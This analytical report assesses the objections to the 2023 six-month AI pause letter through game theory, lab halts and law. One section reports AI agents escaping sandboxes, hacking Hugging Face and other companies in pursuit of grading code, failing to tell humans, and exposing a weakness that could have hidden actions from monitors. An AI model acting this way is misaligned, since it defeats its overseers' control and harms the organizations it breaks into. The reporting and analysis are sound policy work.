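# The 2023 Call for a Six-Month AI Pause: Which Objections Did Events Bear Out?

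## The letter, the objections to it, and how they can be scored

In the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), signatories asked the world's AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4, a language model, earlier the same month. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is a think tank that works on extreme risks from new technology. The pause did not happen. A year later FLI's executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up. Critics had by then objected that nobody could enforce a pause, that it would help China, and that it drew attention from harms already under way, among other objections. Many of these objections were at least partly forecasts, and by December 2026 there is a good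 deal of evidence to check them against.

### What FLI asked for

FLI wanted a "public and verifiable" pause that included "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit, and any system that followed them was to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months was a minimum, but the letter has nothing on how anyone would verify compliance or who would declare the pause over.

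"More powerful than GPT-4" also needs a measure. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), a page of replies to critics, suggested compute as a stand-in for power, so that a pause could cover every training run above some threshold, but it gave no number. A training run is the computation that produces a model from data, and for the largest models it can use thousands of chips for months. Compute is the amount of calculation in the run. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. The systems at issue were frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), OpenAI, Meta and regulators typically used "frontier" to distinguish the largest and potentially riskiest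 models from the rest.

Work below that line could continue. FLI exempted AI development in general and products already on the market, and it wanted more research into making existing systems accurate, interpretable and secure against misuse or failure. It said the request affected "a very small pool of actors".

The letter separately asked policymakers for seven things: regulatory authorities dedicated to AI; oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power; watermarking and provenance systems, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models; auditing and certification; liability for harm that AI causes; public funding for technical safety research; and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. None of these depends on a pause, and some of the letter's harshest critics wanted them too. The DAIR Institute's statement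 (2023), by the researchers behind a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, endorsed the watermarking request and rejected most of the rest of the letter. A later law on audits or watermarks is therefore weak evidence about whether the pause was a good idea.

### Who wrote it and who signed

FLI's staff wrote the letter. They consulted Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent academics in AI, and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The other signatories first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. FLI's list of prominent signatories also includes three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It does not include the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic,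 three of the companies that a pause was meant to bind.

The reported number of signatures varies by source and date. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported over 1,100 on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted 27,565 on 5 May. Prakash (2023) reported over 33,000 in September, but the counter on FLI's page stood at 31,810 in August 2026. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives the highest figure, over 50,000 within two months, which does not fit FLI's counts. The letter leaked before its planned release and people added false names to it, which may explain some of the confusion. "About 30,000" is a safe description. Sources also differ on the letter's date: FLI gives 22 March, while the DAIR statement says it came out on 28 March.

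Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, emailed 143 early signatories and heard back from 37. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Most hoped to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". These 37 chose to reply, so they may not be typical, but FLI's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, also said in an interview that he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted to make the worry respectable (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). Critics were thus attacking a literal proposal that many of its supporters did not expect anyone to carry out.

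### Five objections

The most common objection was that nobody could enforce a pause. Urs Gasser, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, said in TUM (2023) that a moratorium would be impossible to enforce globally.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). On this view, those in the lead would pause while their rivals caught up.

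In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that the letter "distracts from the real issues". They meant harms AI already causes, such as careless misinformation, the use of artists' work without pay, and leaks of personal data.

Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought FLI had damaged its credibility with the developers it needed to persuade. "It hurts the cause," he told Axios in September 2023.

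The last objection is that the six months would be useless, and it came partly from people who feared AI as much as FLI did. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a report on a debate about pausing among people worried about AI catastrophe, said most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a pause would interrupt nothing. The debate's organizers could not find a participant to defend the simple six-month pause. Gasser objected instead that six months is too short to put the rules FLI wanted into effect.

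Some of these objections undercut others. If no lab would have stopped, the pause could not have helped China. If the labs had no big training run due within six months, stopping would have slowed them only a little, which also weakens Schmidt's objection. By 2026, events that supported some of the objections should therefore have weakened others.

### Splitting an objection into steps

The objection that a pause would be unenforceable combines several claims. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* lists at least three: no American agency had clear legal authority to order a halt, violations would be nearly impossible to detect, and nobody could clearly define the forbidden work. Any of these could be right even if the others are wrong. The China objection holds only if American labs stop, Chinese labs continue, the Chinese labs have the chips and knowledge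 to gain ground in those months, and their gains still matter once the Americans restart. If each of these four conditions were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, all four would hold only about 41 per cent of the time, which is a reason to be wary of an objection that sounds plausible at every step.

Forecasting researchers have used the same approach on larger questions. In *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 21 AI experts and 3 forecasters with unusually good records broke the dispute over AI risk into 75 smaller questions, chosen because the answers would change the participants' minds.

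Some steps are predictions about the world, and the record can show whether they came true. Others are conditional claims about what a pause would have done. Both usually rest on a value judgment that no event could refute. The day after the letter made the news, Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, recorded Andrew Ng's complaint that a government halt "sets a terrible precedent". One can check whether governments went on to halt other technologies, but whether that would be terrible is a value judgment.

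| Objection | What the record can settle | What needs an estimate | Value judgment underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could enforce it | Whether labs stopped on their own; whether any government had the power to stop them | Whether a secret training run would have escaped notice | Whether governments ought to halt a technology at all |
| It would help China | How far Chinese labs trailed; whether Beijing restrained its own companies | How much of the gap six months would have closed | How much an American lead is worth |
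| It distracted from present harms | Whether attention, laws and money for present harms fell after March 2023 | Whether they would have been greater without the letter | Which harms come first |
| It cost its authors credibility | Whether developers and officials stopped dealing with them | Whether a milder letter would have achieved more | Whether a hearing is worth a softer warning |
| The time could not be used | When the next large runs began; how long rules and protocols took to write | Whether a pause would have sped that work up | Whether a delay to AI's benefits is a fair price |

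### The pause nobody saw

Most of the trouble lies in the column of estimates. The forecasting site Metaculus handles such claims strictly. As its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* explains, forecasters answer one question twice, under opposite conditions. For instance, they forecast whether Alphabet's market value will fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reaches a 5 per cent market share, and whether it will if Bing does not. Metaculus then scores only the forecast whose condition came true.

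Under that rule, Schmidt's claim can't be scored, because its condition, a six-month pause in 2023, was never met. FLI's belief that the six months would have made AI safer can't be scored either, for the same reason. This is the problem of the unobserved counterfactual. More data about what did happen can narrow the range of reasonable guesses, but it can't remove the problem.

The complaints about distraction and credibility concern the letter itself. Unlike the pause, the letter did happen, so its effects can be looked for, but nobody can observe a 2023 without it for comparison. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought the letter had probably slowed the labs, but admitted it was "impossible to know whether they would've rushed even faster".

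A critic might have predicted in April 2023 that no lab would pause. To test that prediction, we can count a lab as pausing if it publicly stopped or postponed a training run above GPT-4's level because of the letter. A lab with no such run planned does not count. Twelve months after the letter, Aguirre, who had every reason to report a pause, found none among the leading companies, so the prediction was right for 2023.

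Scoring the other sentence, "a pause would have helped China", requires two quantities. The first is the capability lag, the number of months by which the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones. The second is the speed at which Chinese labs would have moved with nobody ahead of them to learn from. If they had kept their full usual speed, a six-month pause would have cut the American lead by six months; at half speed, it would have cut it by three. Researchers can roughly measure the lag, but they have to assume the speed, so they should give the answer as a range and state the assumption next to it.

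### The verdicts, and two ways to get them wrong

Each step gets one of four verdicts, but value judgments get none. A step is *borne out* if events up to December 2026 went the way the critic said, for roughly the reason the critic gave. It is *partly borne out* if it held for some labs, countries or years but not others, or held only in a weaker form. It is *not borne out* if the situation the critic described arose but turned out otherwise, and *untested* if the situation never arose. Untested steps can still come with an estimate, and some estimates are much firmer than others, but even a firm estimate doesn't make a step borne out.

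This report scores the claims people made in 2023 about a pause of at least six months at a handful of labs. In July 2026, staff of rival AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to back tools for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it (Fortune, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of those who signed "don't want a pause". The statement is evidence of how worried the labs' employees are in 2026, but only weak evidence for or against the 2023 proposal.

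Hindsight can be unfair to both the letter and its critics. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) mocked the 2023 letter by noting that three years later "humans are still around". But FLI asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and set no date for a catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's report put the chance of AI destroying the world at around 20 per cent, and someone who accepts that estimate still thinks humanity will probably survive. It would be just as unfair to take the much stronger models of 2026 as proof that everyone who doubted the letter failed to see what was coming, since a critic could expect rapid progress and still think a six-month pause pointless.

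The other mistake is to assume that the letter caused whatever came after it. The Future of Life Institute's six-month review, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), listed a stricter draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House as events "since then". Tegmark went further, telling Albergotti that Senate hearings were part of the letter's success. Gizmodo (2023) drew the opposite lesson from the same months, calling the supposed pause "more like a firing gun" for the industry. But ChatGPT had already made AI a public subject before the letter, and the EU already had a draft law to strengthen. Then on 30 May, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. That warning may well have moved politicians more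 than the letter, which neither man had signed.

An event counts as an effect of the letter only if evidence links the two, such as an official citing the letter, a document referring to it, or a change too sudden and specific for the rival causes to explain. Timing alone is not enough, so a hearing does not count just because it took place in May, after the letter. FLI's claim that UNESCO used the letter to press its member states on AI ethics is the right kind of evidence, though FLI is an interested party.

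## Whether competing labs would stop on their own

The objection that nobody could enforce a pause rests partly on the claim that no lab would stop training while its rivals carried on. In March 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause "sort of a collective action problem" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). He meant that every lab might prefer a pause and still have no reason to go first. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called the idea "not plausibly implementable". By September 2023, FLI's president, Tegmark, had come to agree in part, saying that executives had told him in private that they would like to pause, but that no company could do it alone.

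The claim could mean that labs are willing to stop but competition prevents them, or that they don't want to stop and find it convenient to blame their rivals. The two would have looked the same to outsiders in 2023, but they differ in what would get a lab to stop. A small model helps to distinguish them.

### The race as a game

In a simple model, two labs, A and B, each decide whether to stop frontier training for six months. If both continue, the race goes on as usual and each gets 0. If both stop, each gains 2, the value of extra time to make its systems safe. If only one stops, it loses 2 by falling behind and the other gains 3 by pulling ahead. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

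| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 2, 2 | −2, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

A does better by continuing, whatever it expects B to do. If B stops, A gets 3 by continuing and 2 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 0 by continuing and −2 by stopping. B reasons the same way, so both continue and get 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest version of the "trapped" reading of the objection.

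The trap depends on a lead being worth more than the safety both labs gain by stopping. If pulling ahead were worth only 1, A would stop whenever it was sure that B would, but it still would not stop alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both labs stopping and both labs racing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each lab expects the other to do.

Verification can turn the first game into the second. Suppose the labs agree that either may restart if it catches the other cheating. A lab that cheats undetected gains 3, but if it is caught it gains nothing, because the race resumes on level terms. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, the expected gain from cheating is 3(1 − *p*), which is less than the 2 a lab gains by stopping honestly when *p* is above one third. So the inspectors don't need to be very good. But they can't help a lab whose rival never signed,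 because it still loses 2 if it stops alone.

Fear of disaster can change the labs' incentives more. Suppose each lab that races imposes an expected loss of *k* on both labs, where *k* is the added chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. If both race, each now gets −2*k*. If only one races, it gets 3 − *k* and the other gets −2 − *k*. The dilemma remains while *k* is below 1. Between 1 and 2 it becomes an assurance game, in which each lab does better by stopping only if the other stops too. Above 2, a lab does better by stopping even if its rival races.

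That last result holds only if the labs' risks add together. A lab might instead believe that disaster depends on whether *anyone* continues, so that one lab racing is as dangerous as two. Stopping while its rival trains would then not reduce the risk, and continuing is the better reply to a racing rival however large *k* becomes. Two labs that believe this can keep racing even if both are terrified of disaster. Anthropic has long justified its existence in a similar way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that not building the technology either forgoes its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

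A lab also loses less from a shorter halt. If the loss from falling behind grows evenly with time, a loss of 2 over six months comes to about 0.15 over two weeks and 0.46 over six weeks. A lawsuit, a wave of resignations or damage to the lab's own servers could easily outweigh these smaller losses, so short solo halts should appear well before long ones. In practice, more than two labs are competing, which makes a joint halt harder. Labs can also stop only part of their work, which makes it easier for one to halt alone.

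### Who had anything to stop in 2023

OpenAI was the obvious target of the letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He was not giving way to FLI, since in the same conversation he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, so OpenAI doesn't count as having paused. By November, Altman was saying that work on GPT-5 had begun.

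Google did have something to stop, because it was training a model at or above GPT-4's level in the middle of the six months that FLI had asked for. On 10 May, at its developer conference, it announced that a model called Gemini was in training. It released Gemini in December and reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests. Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2 in July, but neither model matched GPT-4.

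Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the letter's date, and he announced it in July. Mollman reported that in June Musk told a conference in Paris that he had never thought anyone would agree to the pause and had only wanted to say it "for the record". Someone who sincerely wants a pause but expects everyone to ignore it may still decide to join the race, because in the table above continuing is the best reply to a rival who continues. But a latecomer hoping to slow the leaders would have acted the same way.

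All this makes 2023 a weak test of the prediction that no lab would stop. Among the leading labs, only Google is known to have had a training run under way that the pause would clearly have interrupted. It is also unclear whether competition was the reason labs carried on, since a lab that sees nothing to gain from extra time will do so even without rivals. Gomez thought debating human extinction "an absurd use of our time", and Amodei later wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023.

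### What changed in July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a test of their hacking ability. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) identifies two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion on its own and gone to the police days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

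The scale of the incident came out later, after OpenAI invited two nonprofits, the AI evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research, to investigate. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports their finding that over several months more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI systems that work through long tasks without supervision) had escaped environments meant to isolate them. One agent led the attack on Hugging Face, and about 700 followed. OpenAI had at first indicated that the agents wanted to cheat on the test, but METR and Redwood found that they already had a way to cheat and that most were after the grading software's source code. At most six agents considered telling a human, and none did.

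Agents also got into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, considered this breach much more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not bring in outside investigators for it. Outside investigators did examine the Hugging Face attack, but they described their work as brief and relied heavily on AI to read the records.

Nobody was hurt, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal, but by mid-September more than 15 American states had opened investigations into OpenAI. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents at rival labs by date. On 30 July Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 test runs had shown its model Claude hacking three organizations. Meta reported a similar case on 5 August. On 18 September Google admitted that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May, but only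 after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked.

One week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a joint statement to Washington. A day later it had 1,224 signatures, according to thezvi's newsletter commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which gives the full text. The signers wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the world has no tools for slowing together. Pichai made the same argument in 2023. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement, and both of their companies endorsed it.

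The statement supports the "trapped" reading, though signing it required no sacrifice from the companies. The signers were also a minority of employees, making up 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind, according to a tally that thezvi reproduced, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. Meta's chief scientist signed as well. Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the lab missing from the list.

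### Amodei changes his mind about slowing

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", though he saw a path to "a slight moderation". He thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would one day be right, but said it would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by thezvi, singled out the "fundamentally untenable" sentence for criticism. A month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic softened an earlier commitment to pause development if its models showed certain capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

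On 12 September he wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

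Amodei went from thinking that labs could hardly slow down to thinking that they must, but the reversal was limited. He had named a condition in January and by September believed that events had met it. He was also asking for pacing, not a halt to training, and never came to support what FLI had asked for. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

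His proposal also fits the game. He wanted the developers to slow down without losing their commercial position or the American lead, and most of his plan was about getting others to slow down too. Evaluators inside each company would make its promises checkable. Companies in democracies would then coordinate with each other, and governments would do the same after them. Some of that coordination would need government help because competition law restricts it.

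### Three halts

OpenAI paused first, in August, while Anthropic said it did not need to. On 14 August, Anthropic said the safeguards in its risk report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Four days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward after its basic training on text (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It paused because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

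The August measures went further than the two weeks. Right after the incident, OpenAI had blocked its strongest models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, and it let that work restart one piece at a time. It also added monitoring that it estimated would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored work. That extra computing slows research a little for as long as the monitoring lasts.

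When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, it admitted that its systems were getting harder to control and even to monitor, according to StartupCafe's *Noi chiar credem cu sinceritate că AI ar putea ucide toţi oamenii*, a Romanian version of a Reuters story. Four days later Willison (2026) quoted Pachocki as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd".

The trigger for the September halt came on 20 September, when a research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported that the company would restart only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and then attacked its own system to look for others. It would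 not resume training the model that had got out. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* says the halt lasted 11 days, which seems to count from the incident rather than from the later decision to stop everything else.

During those days OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, treats both steps as ones the company will repeat when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

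Anthropic changed course more gradually. By 2 September, less than three weeks after saying that no pause was necessary, it had halted some training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay, which moved the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and costly stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) before starting. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and over 100 more staff were following. Amodei said he would extend the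 delay if the safeguards were still not good enough in January.

| Halt | Length | What stopped | What continued | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold with no end date | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests, including some on Astra | No sign that anyone did; OpenAI reported the pause afterwards |
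| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on weaker models | Hardly; OpenAI judged for itself when to restart |
| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks | Pretraining of the next flagship model | Smaller-scale research, which makes up some of the lost time | In part; outside evaluators have access, but the start date was Anthropic's own plan |

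Outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word. In October, METR and Redwood did report that a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Anthropic's delay poses a different problem, because an inspector can see that a cluster of chips is not training a flagship model but has to rely on the company's own plans to know whether it otherwise would have been.

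### What the other labs did

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known to have halted any frontier training in 2026. Their leaders' statements varied widely, but Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Musk both endorsed Amodei's September essay, with Musk writing "Dario is right", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period. As in 2023, Musk publicly backed a slowdown while his own company, as far as is known, kept training.

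Meta did not join in. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that each lab should set its own pace, and that liability for harm their models cause already gives companies a strong incentive to be careful. TMTPost's *OpenAI刹车，Meta狂飙，AI竞赛的“胜负手”变了*, a Chinese business commentary written during OpenAI's September halt, described Meta as speeding up while OpenAI braked. If that is right, OpenAI stopped while a rival sped up, which critics in 2023 had said no lab would do.

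In early October, Anthropic released a cheaper model, OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface and Google announced a workplace assistant. IBTimes took these launches as a sign that nobody had slowed down, but they are weak evidence, because a company can pause its largest training run and still sell what it has already made, which FLI's letter would also have allowed.

A better test is whether the labs agreed to stop together, and by early December they had not. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. OpenAI later told reporters that it had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing, according to América TeVé's *Anthropic y OpenAI alertan sobre la seguridad de IA*. In a policy paper, OpenAI also promised to push for international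 standards on when development should "slow or stop".

### Do the halts refute the objection?

The claim that "no lab will stop while its rivals continue" is false if taken literally. OpenAI stopped twice in about two months, the first time while its closest rival was publicly declining to. Anthropic is now on a longer pause. Nobody forced either company to stop, and both were competing hard for customers and investors.

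A defender of the objection could fairly reply that the halts were too small to count. OpenAI's two halts lasted a total of 25 days, about a seventh of the six months FLI wanted. Anthropic's six weeks were a little under a quarter, and smaller experiments will recover part of that time. FLI's Aguirre, who had more reason than most to welcome the August halt, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

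The triggers are also better explained by the game than by a change of heart. In both of OpenAI's halts, the danger was in its own research systems: agents had got out, or might get out again. Whatever its competitors did, stopping reduced a risk that OpenAI itself would have to answer for. Another incident would have brought more investigations and probably more resignations. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the August pause. When a lab itself would suffer the consequences of continuing, losing two weeks of ground is a small sacrifice to avoid them. The sacrifice may have been even smaller if chips were scarce, because chips that are not training a model can serve customers. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan.

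One could say that the objection holds until an incident changes a lab's incentives, which fits OpenAI well but Anthropic less well. Amodei said that no incident was behind the November delay, and he announced it 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, when new shareholders might have expected the company to speed up. Anthropic may have been able to delay because of its strong position. WYSO describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the makers of the most capable systems, and a lab near the front has less to fear from losing six weeks than one that is struggling to keep up. Amodei also still had the Hugging Face incident in mind, since he had urged every company to act as if it had happened to them. But he was moved by evidence of danger in general, including the speed at which AI was improving AI, and such evidence can build up without a break-in at one's own company.

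The labs' statements about longer halts have hardly changed since Pichai's remark. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already paused twice themselves when they wrote on 30 November that without common rules a cautious company would lose out to competitors who ignore the risks. Presumably they think a company can survive a halt of weeks but not one of months, which is consistent with the small model's results.

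The claim that no lab would stop on its own is *borne out* for 2023, though few labs had anything to stop. It is *partly borne out* as a general claim about competing labs. Labs have stopped part of their work alone, for days or weeks and on their own terms, when their own models frightened them enough. No leading lab has stopped for six months, and no group of them has stopped together. Nobody has offered them a pause that outsiders could verify, so whether they would have joined one is *untested*.

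## Legal power to order a halt, and the line it would need

In 2023, Brookings pointed out two obstacles to FLI's fallback, a government moratorium. No federal or state body in the United States had clear legal authority to order one, and nobody had a good way to define which training it would forbid. A legislature could grant the authority and still define the forbidden training too poorly for the moratorium to work.

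FLI's moratorium needed governments to have the legal power to stop training. Most measures since 2023 deal only with disclosure, and a few cover the later stage of release, when a company lets outsiders use a model.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Stops training? | Stops release? | Compels disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Repealed January 2025 | No | No | Yes |
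| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Only through a court | Yes, for unreasonably dangerous models | Yes |
| EU AI Act | In force; fines for general-purpose models possible since August 2026 | No | Yes, within the EU | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No | No | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | No | No | Yes, with audits from 2028 |
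| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | No | No | No |

### Laws that mostly compel disclosure

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Companies had to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and share the results of their safety tests. A company that had filed its report could continue training. President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

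In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047. Before training a model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to carry out a "full shutdown", which covered training as well as use. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to order a shutdown, but no agency could have ordered one by itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

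The state laws that followed were milder, and the companies helped make them so. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalled that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic had thought the dangers too vague for good binding rules. The company therefore backed transparency laws, which would give later legislators some evidence. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The version New York's legislature originally passed also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal before the act became law. Illinois added yearly independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as a first for any state. Developers that break these laws risk fines, which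 in New York are capped at $1 million for a first violation.

The European Commission has more power than any of these states. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure their models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 also lets it require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the act doesn't cover research and development before a model reaches the market, so a lab that lost the European market could go on training. Early enforcement has been gentler, with requests for information to more than 30 AI companies (Forkast, 2026).

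The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps like Anthropic's decision to let in independent evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A company that backed out would not break the law, though breaking a promise to the president may hurt it.

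### How Washington took two models offline

In June 2026 no American official had explicit power to block a model's release, but the Commerce Department found a way to do it. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed the model's safeguards against hacking. An executive order signed the week before had asked companies to show new models to the government 30 days before release, but compliance was voluntary.

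On 12 June Commerce sent Anthropic what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter imposes a license requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation, and that the department had used them before to block chip sales to China. This one barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version for trusted organizations. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

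Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the authority plausible, but others were less sure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the two grounds in the letter: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second is a strange basis for an order that covered every foreigner from every country. Commerce had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

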